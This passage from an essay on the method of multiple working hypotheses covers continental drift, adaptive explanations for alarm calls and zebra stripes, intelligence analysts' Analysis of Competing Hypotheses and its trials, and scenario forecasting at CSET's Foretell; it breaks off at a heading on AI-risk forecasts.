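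They applied the ideal unevenly. In 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the shared fossils by proposing that narrow land bridges had risen between the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. Most American geologists accepted them anyway, and a main argument for drift lost its force. A demand for balance can work against a correct theory when people apply it more strictly to new theories than to the view they already hold.

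A scientist who neglects Chamberlin's method gives others a reason to check his evidence more carefully, but he may still be right. Even if Wegener was as one-sided as his critics said, he was right that the continents had moved. Barringer was more one-sided than Wegener, with a fortune at stake, and he was right about the impact but wrong about the iron. Gilbert said in his lecture that personal rivalry biased scientists' judgement, but that the conflict between their theories was useful because each scientist would try hard to disprove the others'.

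New evidence reopened the question of drift in the 1950s, when British geophysicists found that rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents had shifted, and comparisons between India and Australia suggested that the continents had. In the early 1960s Lawrence Morley, and separately Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, derived a more specific prediction. If new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards while the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the rock should carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. By 1966 scientists had confirmed this with sea-floor surveys that the US Navy had funded for military purposes.

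## Zebra stripes and alarm calls: testing adaptive stories against rivals

The magnetic stripes on the sea floor were good evidence for moving continents because the theory of sea-floor spreading implied them and could have been wrong. Biologists explaining an animal's trait often start with the trait already known, and an ingenious person can nearly always think of some advantage it might give.

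### Gould and Lewontin's complaint

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused other evolutionary biologists of accepting such adaptive stories because they were plausible. The title refers to St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. Artists filled the four beneath this dome with mosaics, each showing an evangelist above a man pouring water, and the designs fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. Dr Pangloss, in Voltaire's *Candide*, makes the same mistake when he concludes that noses were made to carry spectacles.

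According to Gould and Lewontin, biologists divided an animal into separate traits and proposed an advantage for each. If one explanation failed, they looked for another. Biologists once thought, for example, that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that the edges worked as a sieve. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer explanation might be right, but objected that biologists usually replaced one failed adaptive story with another when they should also have asked whether the trait was for anything.

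Gould and Lewontin listed several other possibilities. One is chance, because a slightly harmful gene variant can spread by luck in a small population, and a helpful one usually disappears soon after it arises. A new mutation with a selective advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of becoming established, so one with a 1 per cent advantage is lost about 98 times in 100. Another is that the trait is a by-product. A museum label in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin thought the legs had probably shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. They noted that biologists could test this by comparing the proportions of related animals.

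Gould and Lewontin's best example of a missing test involves bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and were aggressive to their mates. In later trials they attacked the model less and almost ignored their mates. Barash reasoned that a male has more to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid, when he could still end up raising another male's young. But by the second trial the males might have recognised the dummy. Gould and Lewontin proposed showing some males the model for the first time after laying. These males should be fairly calm if Barash's explanation is right, but should attack if the earlier males had calmed down because they recognised the dummy.

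When another group repeated the work on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The group suggested that replacement mates were scarce in this species and common in Barash's, which would make both results consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory was if it could not fail in a careful study.

This is close to Chamberlin's complaint about ruling theories and to Platt's about explanations that fit any result, but Gould and Lewontin name neither man. They appeal to Darwin, who thought natural selection was the main cause of evolution but not the only one. Other biologists do invoke the earlier writers. Elliott and Brook wanted ecologists to go back to Chamberlin, and Fudge hands out Platt's article. Paul Sherman ran one of the best tests of rival adaptive explanations without citing Chamberlin or Platt, so biologists could evidently arrive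 at the practice without using either man's name for it.

### Mayr's reply

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr agreed with much of this criticism, but in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (Mayr, 1983) he saw nothing wrong with trying another hypothesis when the first one fails, since every science does it. Researchers studying bird navigation, for example, had investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism, smell and other cues one after another. Asking what a body part is for had also been very productive. William Harvey's question about why veins have valves helped him discover the circulation of the blood, and Mayr doubted that anyone would know what the thymus or the pituitary does if physiologists had not assumed that they have a function.

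The bird example is weaker than it looks. A pigeon that gets home must have used some cue, so if it didn't use the sun, it used something else. But ruling out one advantage of a trait doesn't show that the trait has another, since it may have no function at all.

Mayr also argued that biologists should turn to chance only after every attempt to explain a trait by selection has failed. His reason was that almost any trait could have arisen by chance, and nobody can prove that a particular one did, whereas a biologist can show that selection would favour it. But as Gould and Lewontin had already observed, people can always invent more adaptive stories, so under Mayr's rule biologists might never consider the other explanations. His argument also works better for chance than for by-product explanations, which do make predictions, as the *Tyrannosaurus* example shows. Developing the by-product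 explanation alongside the adaptive ones seems better than keeping it in reserve.

Mayr was more persuasive on how to test a claimed advantage. Fleas have bristles and spines of many shapes, and unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host have often evolved similar ones. The bristles match the host's hair so closely that an expert can glance at a new species of flea and correctly describe some features of its host. A biologist who suspects that a trait suits some feature of the environment can therefore check whether other species that face that feature have evolved the trait too.

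Other biologists have defended the adaptationist approach on similar terms. Queller (1995) thought that Mayr and others had effectively answered the arguments in *Spandrels*, and attributed the paper's lasting appeal to its rhetoric. MacDougall-Shackleton (2011), in *The levels of analysis revisited*, recommended assuming that a behaviour has a function to generate hypotheses, provided that researchers then test them and are prepared to reject them. That condition leaves little disagreement with Gould and Lewontin, who said they would object much less if adaptive explanations could fail an explicit test.

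### Why ground squirrels give alarm calls

Belding's ground squirrels live in mountain meadows in the American West. When a predator such as a weasel or coyote approaches, some sit up and call repeatedly, often for several minutes. This seems to help everyone except the caller. Sherman (1977), in *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls*, set out six possible advantages of calling, worked out what each would imply about the squirrels' behavior, and compared those implications with what the animals did.

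| Possible benefit of calling | Prediction | What Sherman found |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the predator to other squirrels | Listeners panic, bunch together or mob the predator | Most sat up or ran to a rock, and callers sat in plain view |
| Discourages the predator from attacking | Predators turn away from callers | Predators stalked or chased 14 of 107 callers and 8 of 168 non-callers |
| Warns relatives | Animals with relatives nearby call more | Breeding females with living female relatives called more |
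| Helps the group survive | Separate groups contain different shares of callers | He heard calls in all six other populations he visited with a dog |
| Stops the predator returning after a successful hunt | Predators come back to the sites of kills, and young females call more than old ones | Predators came back no sooner than to other sites, and older females called more |
| Earns a warning in return later | Squirrels call less around animals that never call | The presence of unrelated non-callers made no clear difference |

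Sherman could do this because he knew the squirrels' families. Researchers had been marking them at Tioga Pass Meadow in California since 1969, and he and his assistants watched them for 3,082 hours over three summers. They saw predators and marked squirrels together 102 times, and 67 of those predators were long-tailed weasels.

Females settle close to where they were born, while males leave. At one year old, females lived an average of 38 metres from their birthplace and males 224 metres. If calls warn relatives, females should therefore do most of the calling. At least one female called on 40 of the 47 occasions when only females were present, and at least one male called on 4 of the 22 occasions when only males were present.

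A difference between the sexes could have other causes, so the comparisons among breeding females are more informative. Those with a living daughter or granddaughter, but no other known relatives, called on 18 of 27 occasions, compared with 5 of 24 for females with no known relatives. Those with a living mother or sister but no descendants called on 13 of 18 occasions, compared with 3 of 17 for females without relatives. The second comparison suggests that females call to protect other relatives as well as offspring. This may not hold for other species. Among yellow-bellied marmots, mothers with newly emerged pups call the most, and relatedness to the rest of the group explains almost none of the variation in calling.

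Some results fit the warning-relatives explanation less well. Females with living relatives called about as readily when the relatives were absent as when they were present, though Sherman had only 32 observations on this point. The baseline rate, for females without known relatives, also varied. In a separate comparison with non-breeding females, breeding females without known relatives called on 14 of 19 occasions, more often than the females with daughters, and Sherman does not explain the difference. The case for warning relatives depends on the agreement of several small comparisons.

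Sherman found no evidence that calls divert predators, discourage them or stop them returning. He did not rule out benefits to the group or returned favours, but judged that these, if they exist, matter less than warning relatives. The squirrels' groups consist mostly of mothers, daughters, sisters and nieces, so helping the group and helping relatives predict much the same behaviour, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

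All six explanations on Sherman's list are adaptive, the restriction Gould and Lewontin complained about. An obvious seventh explanation is that the call is a cry of fright with no benefit. A frightened cry should come mainly from the animal in most danger, but Sherman found that the squirrel closest to the predator called first on only 14 of the 68 occasions when he could identify it. Fright also does not explain why females with relatives called more than females without.

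### Five explanations of zebra stripes

Biologists have argued about why zebras have stripes since Darwin's time. Nobody can watch the stripes evolve, so Caro, Izzo and colleagues (2014), in *The function of zebra stripes*, compared all seven living species in the horse family and 20 subspecies, some now extinct. The three zebra species have bold stripes, the African wild ass has thin stripes on its legs, and the three Asian species have none. They scored the stripes on different parts of the body and measured how much of each animal's historical range overlapped with conditions relevant to each explanation. They also adjusted for ancestry, because closely related animals can share a coat pattern by inheriting it.

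| Explanation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage among trees | Woodland | No reliable link |
| Confusing or deterring predators | Ranges of lions and spotted hyaenas | Some links between species, none between subspecies |
| Keeping cool | Areas where maximum temperatures reach 25 to 30°C | No link |
| Social signalling | Average and maximum group size | No link |
| Avoiding biting flies | Range of tsetse flies, and areas suited to horseflies for months at a time | Links with stripes on every part of the body scored, between subspecies |

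Horseflies were the best match for stripes on the face, neck, flanks, rump and legs, and tsetse flies for those on the belly. Other evidence also counts against the idea that stripes confuse predators. *Zebra stripes, tabanid biting flies and the aperture effect* reports that lions across 40 African sites kill more zebras than expected from the number of zebras there. This is strong evidence against a large protective effect, but lions might kill even more zebras if zebras had no stripes.

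The evidence for the fly explanation has several weaknesses, some of which Caro and colleagues acknowledged. Stripes evolved only once in this family, so 20 subspecies provide much less evidence than 20 independent cases would. No range maps exist for the thousands of horsefly species, so the researchers estimated where horseflies thrive from temperature and humidity. They tried 12 versions of this estimate, from one suitable month a year to 12 in a row, and used whichever best matched each stripe measurement. Temperature had six versions and woodland one, so the fly explanation had more chances to fit.

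A year later, Larison and her co-workers reached a different result in *How the zebra got its stripes* (2015), which compared only plains zebras and found that temperature best predicted their stripes. The two findings are compatible, because why zebras have stripes is a different question from why some plains zebras have more than others. Warm places may also have more biting flies. UC Davis' *Why zebras have stripes* notes that neither group knew how well temperature and humidity predict the nuisance from flies, so more maps of the same kind were unlikely to settle the matter.

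Larison's group conceded that cooling does not easily explain striped legs, and suggested that leg stripes might be a genetic side effect of stripes on the torso. A reply, *Concordance on zebra stripes*, pointed out that some wild asses have striped legs and plain bodies, so the body stripes might instead be the side effect. Both are by-product explanations of the kind Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider, and they came up only because the researchers had scored each part of the body separately.

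### Horses in coats and barrels in hides

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in nature. In *Benefits of zebra stripes*, Caro, Argueta and colleagues (2019) had each of seven horses wear a black, a white and a striped cloth coat for 30 minutes each, in random order. Far fewer horseflies landed on the striped coat than on the others. Flies landed on the horses' bare heads at similar rates whichever coat the horse wore. This makes it unlikely that the horse's smell or movement, or a change in the number of flies nearby, explains the result.

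The coats were commercial products made of different fabrics, and the observers knew what they were testing, so either factor could have affected the results. But observations of live animals on the same English farm agreed with the experiment. Flies circled zebras and horses at rates that did not differ significantly, but landed on zebras about once every four minutes and on horses about once a minute. Video showed that flies slowed down before reaching a horse but not before reaching a zebra, and often bumped into the zebra. *Cows painted with zebra-like striping can avoid biting fly attack* later reported the same benefit in cows.

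These experiments show that stripes keep flies off. They are much weaker evidence against heat control, because stripes that evolved to cool zebras could also happen to confuse flies. Alison Cobb, an amateur naturalist who defends heat control with her husband, the zoologist Stephen Cobb, accepts Caro's findings. But she told News of Bahrain that biting flies seem "too unimportant an effect" to have driven the evolution of stripes, since they attack in certain places and seasons while overheating threatens every zebra. Experiments with coats cannot settle how strongly each danger acted in the past. Caro's side replies that African horseflies carry several diseases that kill zebras, and that zebras' thin coats make them easy to bite.

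The idea that stripes keep zebras cool needs a separate test. In *Experimental evidence that stripes do not cool zebras*, researchers covered water-filled metal barrels with zebra, horse or cattle hides or with painted patterns, left them outdoors for four months and measured the temperature inside. Striped barrels were no cooler than grey ones, even on hot days.

The Cobbs objected that the barrels were a poor substitute for living zebras. They had measured the temperatures of a stallion and a mare in Kenya, and of a zebra hide draped over a clothes-horse. According to ScienceAlert, the hide became up to 15°C hotter than the living animals' coats, and the living animals raised the hairs on their black stripes. The Cobbs think the raised hairs, sweat, and small air currents between the hot black stripes and cooler white ones work together to cool the animal. If they are right, the barrel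 test relied on the false auxiliary assumption that a dead hide behaves like a living one.

This is a reasonable objection to the barrels, but the Kenyan measurements are weak evidence for cooling. They compare living animals, which can sweat whatever their colour, with dried hides, which cannot, so they don't isolate the effect of stripes. A better test would compare striped and plain coats on living animals in the same sun, and measure body temperature instead of skin temperature. In *Zebras' stripes could be used to control their temperature, reveals new study* (2019), Alison Cobb agreed that others would need to gather more evidence. For now the fly explanation has much stronger support, and heat control remains possible as a smaller or additional benefit.

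### Explanations that are not rivals

Some disputes in biology continue because people treat compatible explanations as rivals. In MacDougall-Shackleton's example, one biologist says that male birds sing in spring to attract mates, and another says that they sing because their testosterone has risen. The first is explaining what singing is for and the second how it works, so evidence for one explanation is not evidence against the other. Biologists call these different levels of analysis. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four kinds of question about any behaviour: its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history.

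Zebra research has the same division. Takács, Száz and colleagues (2022), in *Sunlit zebra stripes may confuse the thermal perception of blood vessels*, proposed that horseflies find blood by sensing slightly warmer skin above the vessels, and that the temperature differences between sunlit black and white stripes hide this warmth. This proposal explains how stripes deter flies, so it doesn't compete with the claim that their function is to deter flies. A working mechanism would still support that claim indirectly, because, as *Why don't horseflies land on zebras?* observes, a proposed function is less credible when nobody knows how it works.

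Explanations at the same level can also be compatible. Caro and colleagues found that flies fail to slow down before they reach a zebra, while Takács and colleagues tested flies already walking on a surface. Both effects could protect the same animal. MacDougall-Shackleton advises researchers to check whether two hypotheses, whatever their level, exclude each other before treating evidence for one as evidence against the other.

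Stripes could deter flies and cool the animal a little, just as rivers and ice both shaped the Great Lakes basins. Traditional statistical methods are poorly suited to such cases. In null hypothesis testing, a researcher asks whether the data would be surprising if some factor had no effect. Rejecting "no effect" for flies does not show whether temperature matters, and if the researcher tests each factor separately, several that occur in the same places may all appear significant.

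Elliott and Brook connect Chamberlin's method with the debate between this approach and model selection, whose theoretical foundations they think users of null hypothesis tests often understand poorly. In model selection, the researcher writes each explanation, or combination of explanations, as a statistical model and compares them all on the same data. A common score is the Akaike information criterion:

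AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *L* is the probability that the model gives to the data when its adjustable numbers are set to their best-fitting values, and *k* is how many of those numbers there are. Lower scores are better, so adding a cause improves a model's score only if the better fit outweighs the penalty for the extra adjustable numbers. If Δ is the gap between a model's score and the best score, the model's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), scaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

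Suppose a model with only flies scores best, one with flies and hyaenas is 2 points worse, and one with only temperature is 6 points worse. Their weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A factor's importance is the sum of the weights of all the models that include it, so it is about 0.96 for flies, 0.26 for hyaenas and 0.04 for temperature. Caro and colleagues calculated importance this way in 2014, using a version of the same score and models with up to six factors. For face stripes across subspecies, horseflies had an importance of 0.87 and no other factor exceeded 0.18. For leg stripes, horseflies again had 0.87, but hyaenas had 0.56 and so remained a possible second cause.

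The weights are seriously limited because they always add up to 1, even if every model on the list is wrong. A high weight means only that a model did better than the others on the list. If a researcher forgot to include the true explanation, some model will still rank first, and the weights won't show that anything is missing.

Even so, these explanations have beaten their listed rivals, which most adaptive stories have not done. At the outset, the idea that alarm calls warn relatives was no more plausible than the idea that they discourage predators, and many people would have guessed that stripes provide camouflage before guessing that they deter flies. But the surviving explanations made predictions that could have failed, on points where at least one rival predicted something else. Coyotes and weasels might have avoided the callers, and flies might have landed on the striped coats as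 often as on the black ones.

Gould and Lewontin retell the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's story about an explanation that did fail. The philosopher Herbert Spencer visited Galton's laboratory to have his fingerprints taken, and Galton told him that nobody knew how the ridges arose. Spencer said they obviously protected the delicate openings of the sweat glands, and he developed the idea at length. Galton replied that the arguments were "beautiful and deserved to be true", but that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

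## Intelligence analysts: does listing rival hypotheses improve judgement?

Intelligence analysts can seldom check an explanation as easily as Galton could check Spencer's, by looking at a fingertip. They have to judge a foreign government's intentions from reports that are incomplete, often contradictory and sometimes planted. Many in the United States and Britain learn a method much like Chamberlin's and Platt's, and psychologists have tested it in randomised trials.

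### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for analysts working on particularly difficult problems, and described it in a chapter of the same name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). Heuer thought most analysts did what Chamberlin had warned against, choosing a likely answer and stopping once the evidence seemed to support it. Like Railsback, he wanted the alternatives written down, and he divided the method into eight steps.

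1. List the possible hypotheses, with the help of colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened by now but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
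5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest things are taking a different course.

Heuer called evidence diagnostic if it helps analysts choose between hypotheses. A high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. In an example Heuer invented, analysts ask whether Iraq will retaliate for the 1993 American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question is worthless as evidence because he might say one thing and do the other.

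Suppose a government moves 80,000 troops to a neighbour's border, and analysts consider three explanations.

| Evidence | Invasion | Threat to win concessions | Military exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 troops and their tanks at the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Fresh blood supplies arrive at field hospitals | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Diplomats keep repeating one demand | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
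| The army books trains home for next month | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Satellite pictures of the tanks would lead every news bulletin, but the analyst removes that row because all three explanations predict the tanks. The analyst chooses among the explanations mostly by looking at the blood and the train bookings, which few newspapers would report. The row on tanks would be worth keeping if the list also included "nothing unusual is happening", because the tanks would be the best evidence against it.

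Counting the items against each hypothesis leaves invasion and threat tied. Heuer allowed analysts to replace the marks with probabilities, which can break the tie. Suppose the blood supplies have a 60 per cent chance of appearing before an invasion and a 10 per cent chance during a threat, while the train bookings have chances of 20 and 60 per cent. The likelihood ratios are 6 and 1/3, which multiply to favour invasion by 2 to 1. But ACH has no step for including how often governments that mass troops like this go on to invade. If they bluff five times as often as they invade, the final odds are 5 to 2 in favour of a threat.

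Heuer also warned analysts not to confuse an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested several. Analysts should have expected to see no signs if India was hiding its preparations, so their absence was poor evidence against a test. Heuer recommended that anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" first ask whether they could expect to see any.

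### Fifty analysts and four tribes

ACH spread after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. A 2004 American law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind, and ACH went into official American and British handbooks. There were few trials of ACH, and they were small, although Heuer had called it a "proven process". Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reviewed the early ones in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. In a 2008 trial with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among those with no experience of analysis. Another trial that year had no comparison group, because all nine groups of three students used ACH. In a third, with 27 junior engineers, ACH did not consistently beat two other techniques.

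David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported a larger trial in 2018. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with 14 months' experience on average, took part during their regular training. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. The other 25 learned it only after the experiment.

All the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes, Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the region's population. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and whether he had a job, and the percentage of each tribe to which each fact applied. A truth serum ensured that his answers were true. If each fact counts as separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 8 per cent for Acanda, 15 per cent for Bango, 46 per cent for Conda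 and 31 per cent for Dengo.

| Measure | Used ACH | Did not use ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

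Random guessing would have picked the right tribe a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but both groups' totals were far higher. The ACH group's totals and errors were somewhat worse, but with so few people those differences could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that ACH did not greatly improve judgement, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

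ACH did help analysts to recognise which facts were useful, which is the purpose of the matrix. But within the ACH group, those who recognised them best were hardly any more accurate than the rest. Mandel and his co-authors suggested that the cause may be the way ACH combines evidence. In the version these analysts learned, they score each item of evidence against each hypothesis from −2 to +2, then add up only the negative scores. A hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts therefore scores −2, and loses to a hypothesis that has little support but is only mildly contradicted by one item, which scores −1.

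Everyone in the trial received the same four hypotheses, so the experiment compared Heuer's rules with a looser way of weighing the same list. The researchers told the comparison group to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic facts and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of those 25 analysts drew a matrix without any training. The trial did not test Chamberlin's main advice or show whether having a list is better than starting with one favourite.

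### Training and realism

Only 5 of the 25 analysts trained in ACH judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as they had learned to do, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Defenders of ACH can therefore object that the trial measured what analysts do after ACH training, rather than what ACH would achieve if they followed it exactly. But agencies have to rely on what analysts actually do, and Dhami and colleagues pointed out that the British defence handbook also departs from Heuer's rules. Following the rules more strictly might not have helped, since the rule that most analysts ignored throws away useful information.

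More training in ACH might help, but other training has worked in less time. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a probability lesson of less than an hour, given to forecasters in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. It improved their accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. The tasks were different, so the results can't be compared directly with those for ACH.

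The other common objection is that real analysts never get exact percentages or prisoners on truth serum. The researchers replied that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This reply is only partly convincing, because Heuer designed the early steps for difficulties that the tribe problem lacked, such as hypotheses nobody has thought of, missing evidence and opponents who lie. The trial also supplied all the hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people find them.

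Later trials addressed part of this objection. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) reports an experiment, first published in 2020, in which participants received evidence from sources of varying reliability. Those who used ACH still did no better. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario, or the effect of the order in which people received the evidence.

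Some researchers also doubt that analysts have as much confirmation bias as Heuer supposed. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question directly. In the tribe trial, most of the untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow weighed evidence both for and against each tribe.

Heuer also argued that the matrix leaves a record that colleagues can check and argue over, which would be valuable even if accuracy stayed the same. But 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own final matrix, so anyone checking the matrix would have misunderstood their reasoning. All 16 untrained analysts whose working and answer could be compared gave an answer that matched their working.

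### Corrections after the judgement

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami got much larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. They first corrected each person's probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent. For example, if someone gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, and the smallest overall correction subtracts 5 points from each, leaving 15, 25, 35 and 25. These corrections cut the average error from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the two groups. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging as few as three people gave most of that benefit.

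These improvements look less impressive beside simple answers. An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have had an average error of 13.5 points, better than the typical corrected answer. Someone who copied the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 9.5 points, about as good as the average of 50 trained professionals. That person would have named the wrong tribe, though, and averaging made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error but did not improve the ranking.

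Some evidence also comes from real intelligence work. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that forecasts from a classified prediction market, where analysts could see the group's combined estimate, were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel, who had urged agencies to look at such methods, thought readers should be somewhat sceptical about both the size of the advantage and its cause.

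An analyst can't use either correction to work out which hypotheses to consider or to notice that one is missing. Chamberlin's list and the statistical corrections deal with different mistakes, so an agency could reasonably use both.

### Question clusters

In Heuer's last step, the analyst names future events to watch for but doesn't say how likely they are. Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a way to include these probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had led the team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament every year from 2010 to 2014 by pooling the judgements of a large, varied group.

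Scoblic and Tetlock wanted to combine scenario planning and forecasting, which their practitioners often regard as incompatible. Scenario planners imagine several broad futures, usually without saying which is likeliest. Forecasters give probabilities, but only for questions precise enough that nobody can dispute the answer later. Treasurers Roundtable's slides *Strategic Foresight* (2021) contrast "Will I fall in love?", which is too vague to score, with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" The precise question is also much narrower, and a government that wants to know whether it is heading for a cold war will not learn much from one forecast about tariffs.

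Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggested writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. Together, the answers could show which scenario the world is moving towards, though no single answer would settle it. Forecasts of the answers give an early indication before the events themselves happen. Several answers that all depend on one trade dispute should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

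### Foretell's three futures

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version in 2020 on a public forecasting site called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, tension between the United States and China rises while the AI industry booms. In Virtually Integrated, the industry booms and tension falls. In Domestic & Securitized, tension rises, the economy weakens and AI companies depend more on military money. CSET left out a future in which both tension and the AI industry decline, because the experts it consulted thought this unlikely.

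The researchers split each scenario into "predictors", trends that should come before it, and chose measurable quantities for each trend. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had signed up to forecast these quantities. The researchers divided the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data by the width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval, so that a departure from a steady trend counted for more than an equal departure from an erratic one. For example, the crowd expected US–China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the result was 0.9.

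| Predictor | Crowd's departure from trend | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tension | +0.6 | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Defence Department AI research | +0.2 | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Commercial AI research | +0.2 | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | Falls | Rises | No prediction |
| Remote technology work | +5.2 | Steady or falls | Rises | No prediction |

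Page and colleagues tentatively concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. The first two rows support this but don't distinguish between the two, because both scenarios predict the same thing. The commercial research figure slightly favoured Tense Economic-Security Balance. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and relations with China were worse, so that scenario came closest of the three on the two main questions, though one outcome is little evidence for the method.

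By far the largest number in the table points to Virtually Integrated, the scenario they thought least likely. Adding up each scenario's column would have put it first by a wide margin. The researchers sensibly refused to do this, saying it would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of predictors. The remote work figure illustrates the problem. The pandemic had sent programmers home in 2020, which would probably have happened in any of the three futures, so the figure, like the tanks at the border, was striking but did little to distinguish the scenarios. Departure from trend measures how surprising a forecast is. Choosing between scenarios requires a likelihood ratio, and Foretell didn't ask for the probabilities needed to calculate one.

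### Using the crowd to settle a disagreement

CSET's next attempt started from an existing disagreement instead of scenarios its staff had written. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) interviewed 17 people from the military, industry and universities about the future relationship between the Defence Department and Silicon Valley. Ten expected it to improve over five years, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. Page used the interviews to choose 19 measurable quantities, asked the 17 to forecast them, and compared their answers with more than 2,700 forecasts from 382 Foretell users.

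The optimists and the others differed significantly on three of the 19. The optimists expected higher revenue for big technology companies, more valuable military contracts for them, and fewer Americans with low confidence in the military. The crowd sided with the less optimistic group on all three. Nearly half the optimists also thought a stronger technology industry would improve the relationship, while nobody in the other group did. Forecasts of the industry's strength could not have settled that disagreement, because it was about the effects of that strength.

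This was a better design, because the questions came from the people whose disagreement the forecasts were meant to inform. But the results are fragile, because 17 people are very few to divide into two groups, and with 19 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Page presented the study as a proof of concept. The crowd's agreement with one group also doesn't show that the crowd was right, though in March 2021 CSET had reported early results in which its forecasters were beating projections from past data.

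### After Foretell

In January 2022 Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER, which the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs ran to support US government decisions. In 2024 RAND took it over with Cultivate Labs and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People from that initiative and the forecasting site Metaculus later extended the idea of question clusters. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman recommend keeping only the questions whose answers would be most informative, then revising the scenarios as forecasts change and whenever an answer contradicts an important assumption. One of their examples is the question of how AI will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. Choosing questions this way should help avoid Foretell's problem with remote work.

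The RAND initiative has since closed. Its archive contains 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people and the results of the 298 scored questions. Researchers can use those results to measure how well the crowd answered, but they would need a separate test to find out whether the answers helped anyone choose between scenarios.

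## Two searches for a forecast that would settle a dispute about AI risk

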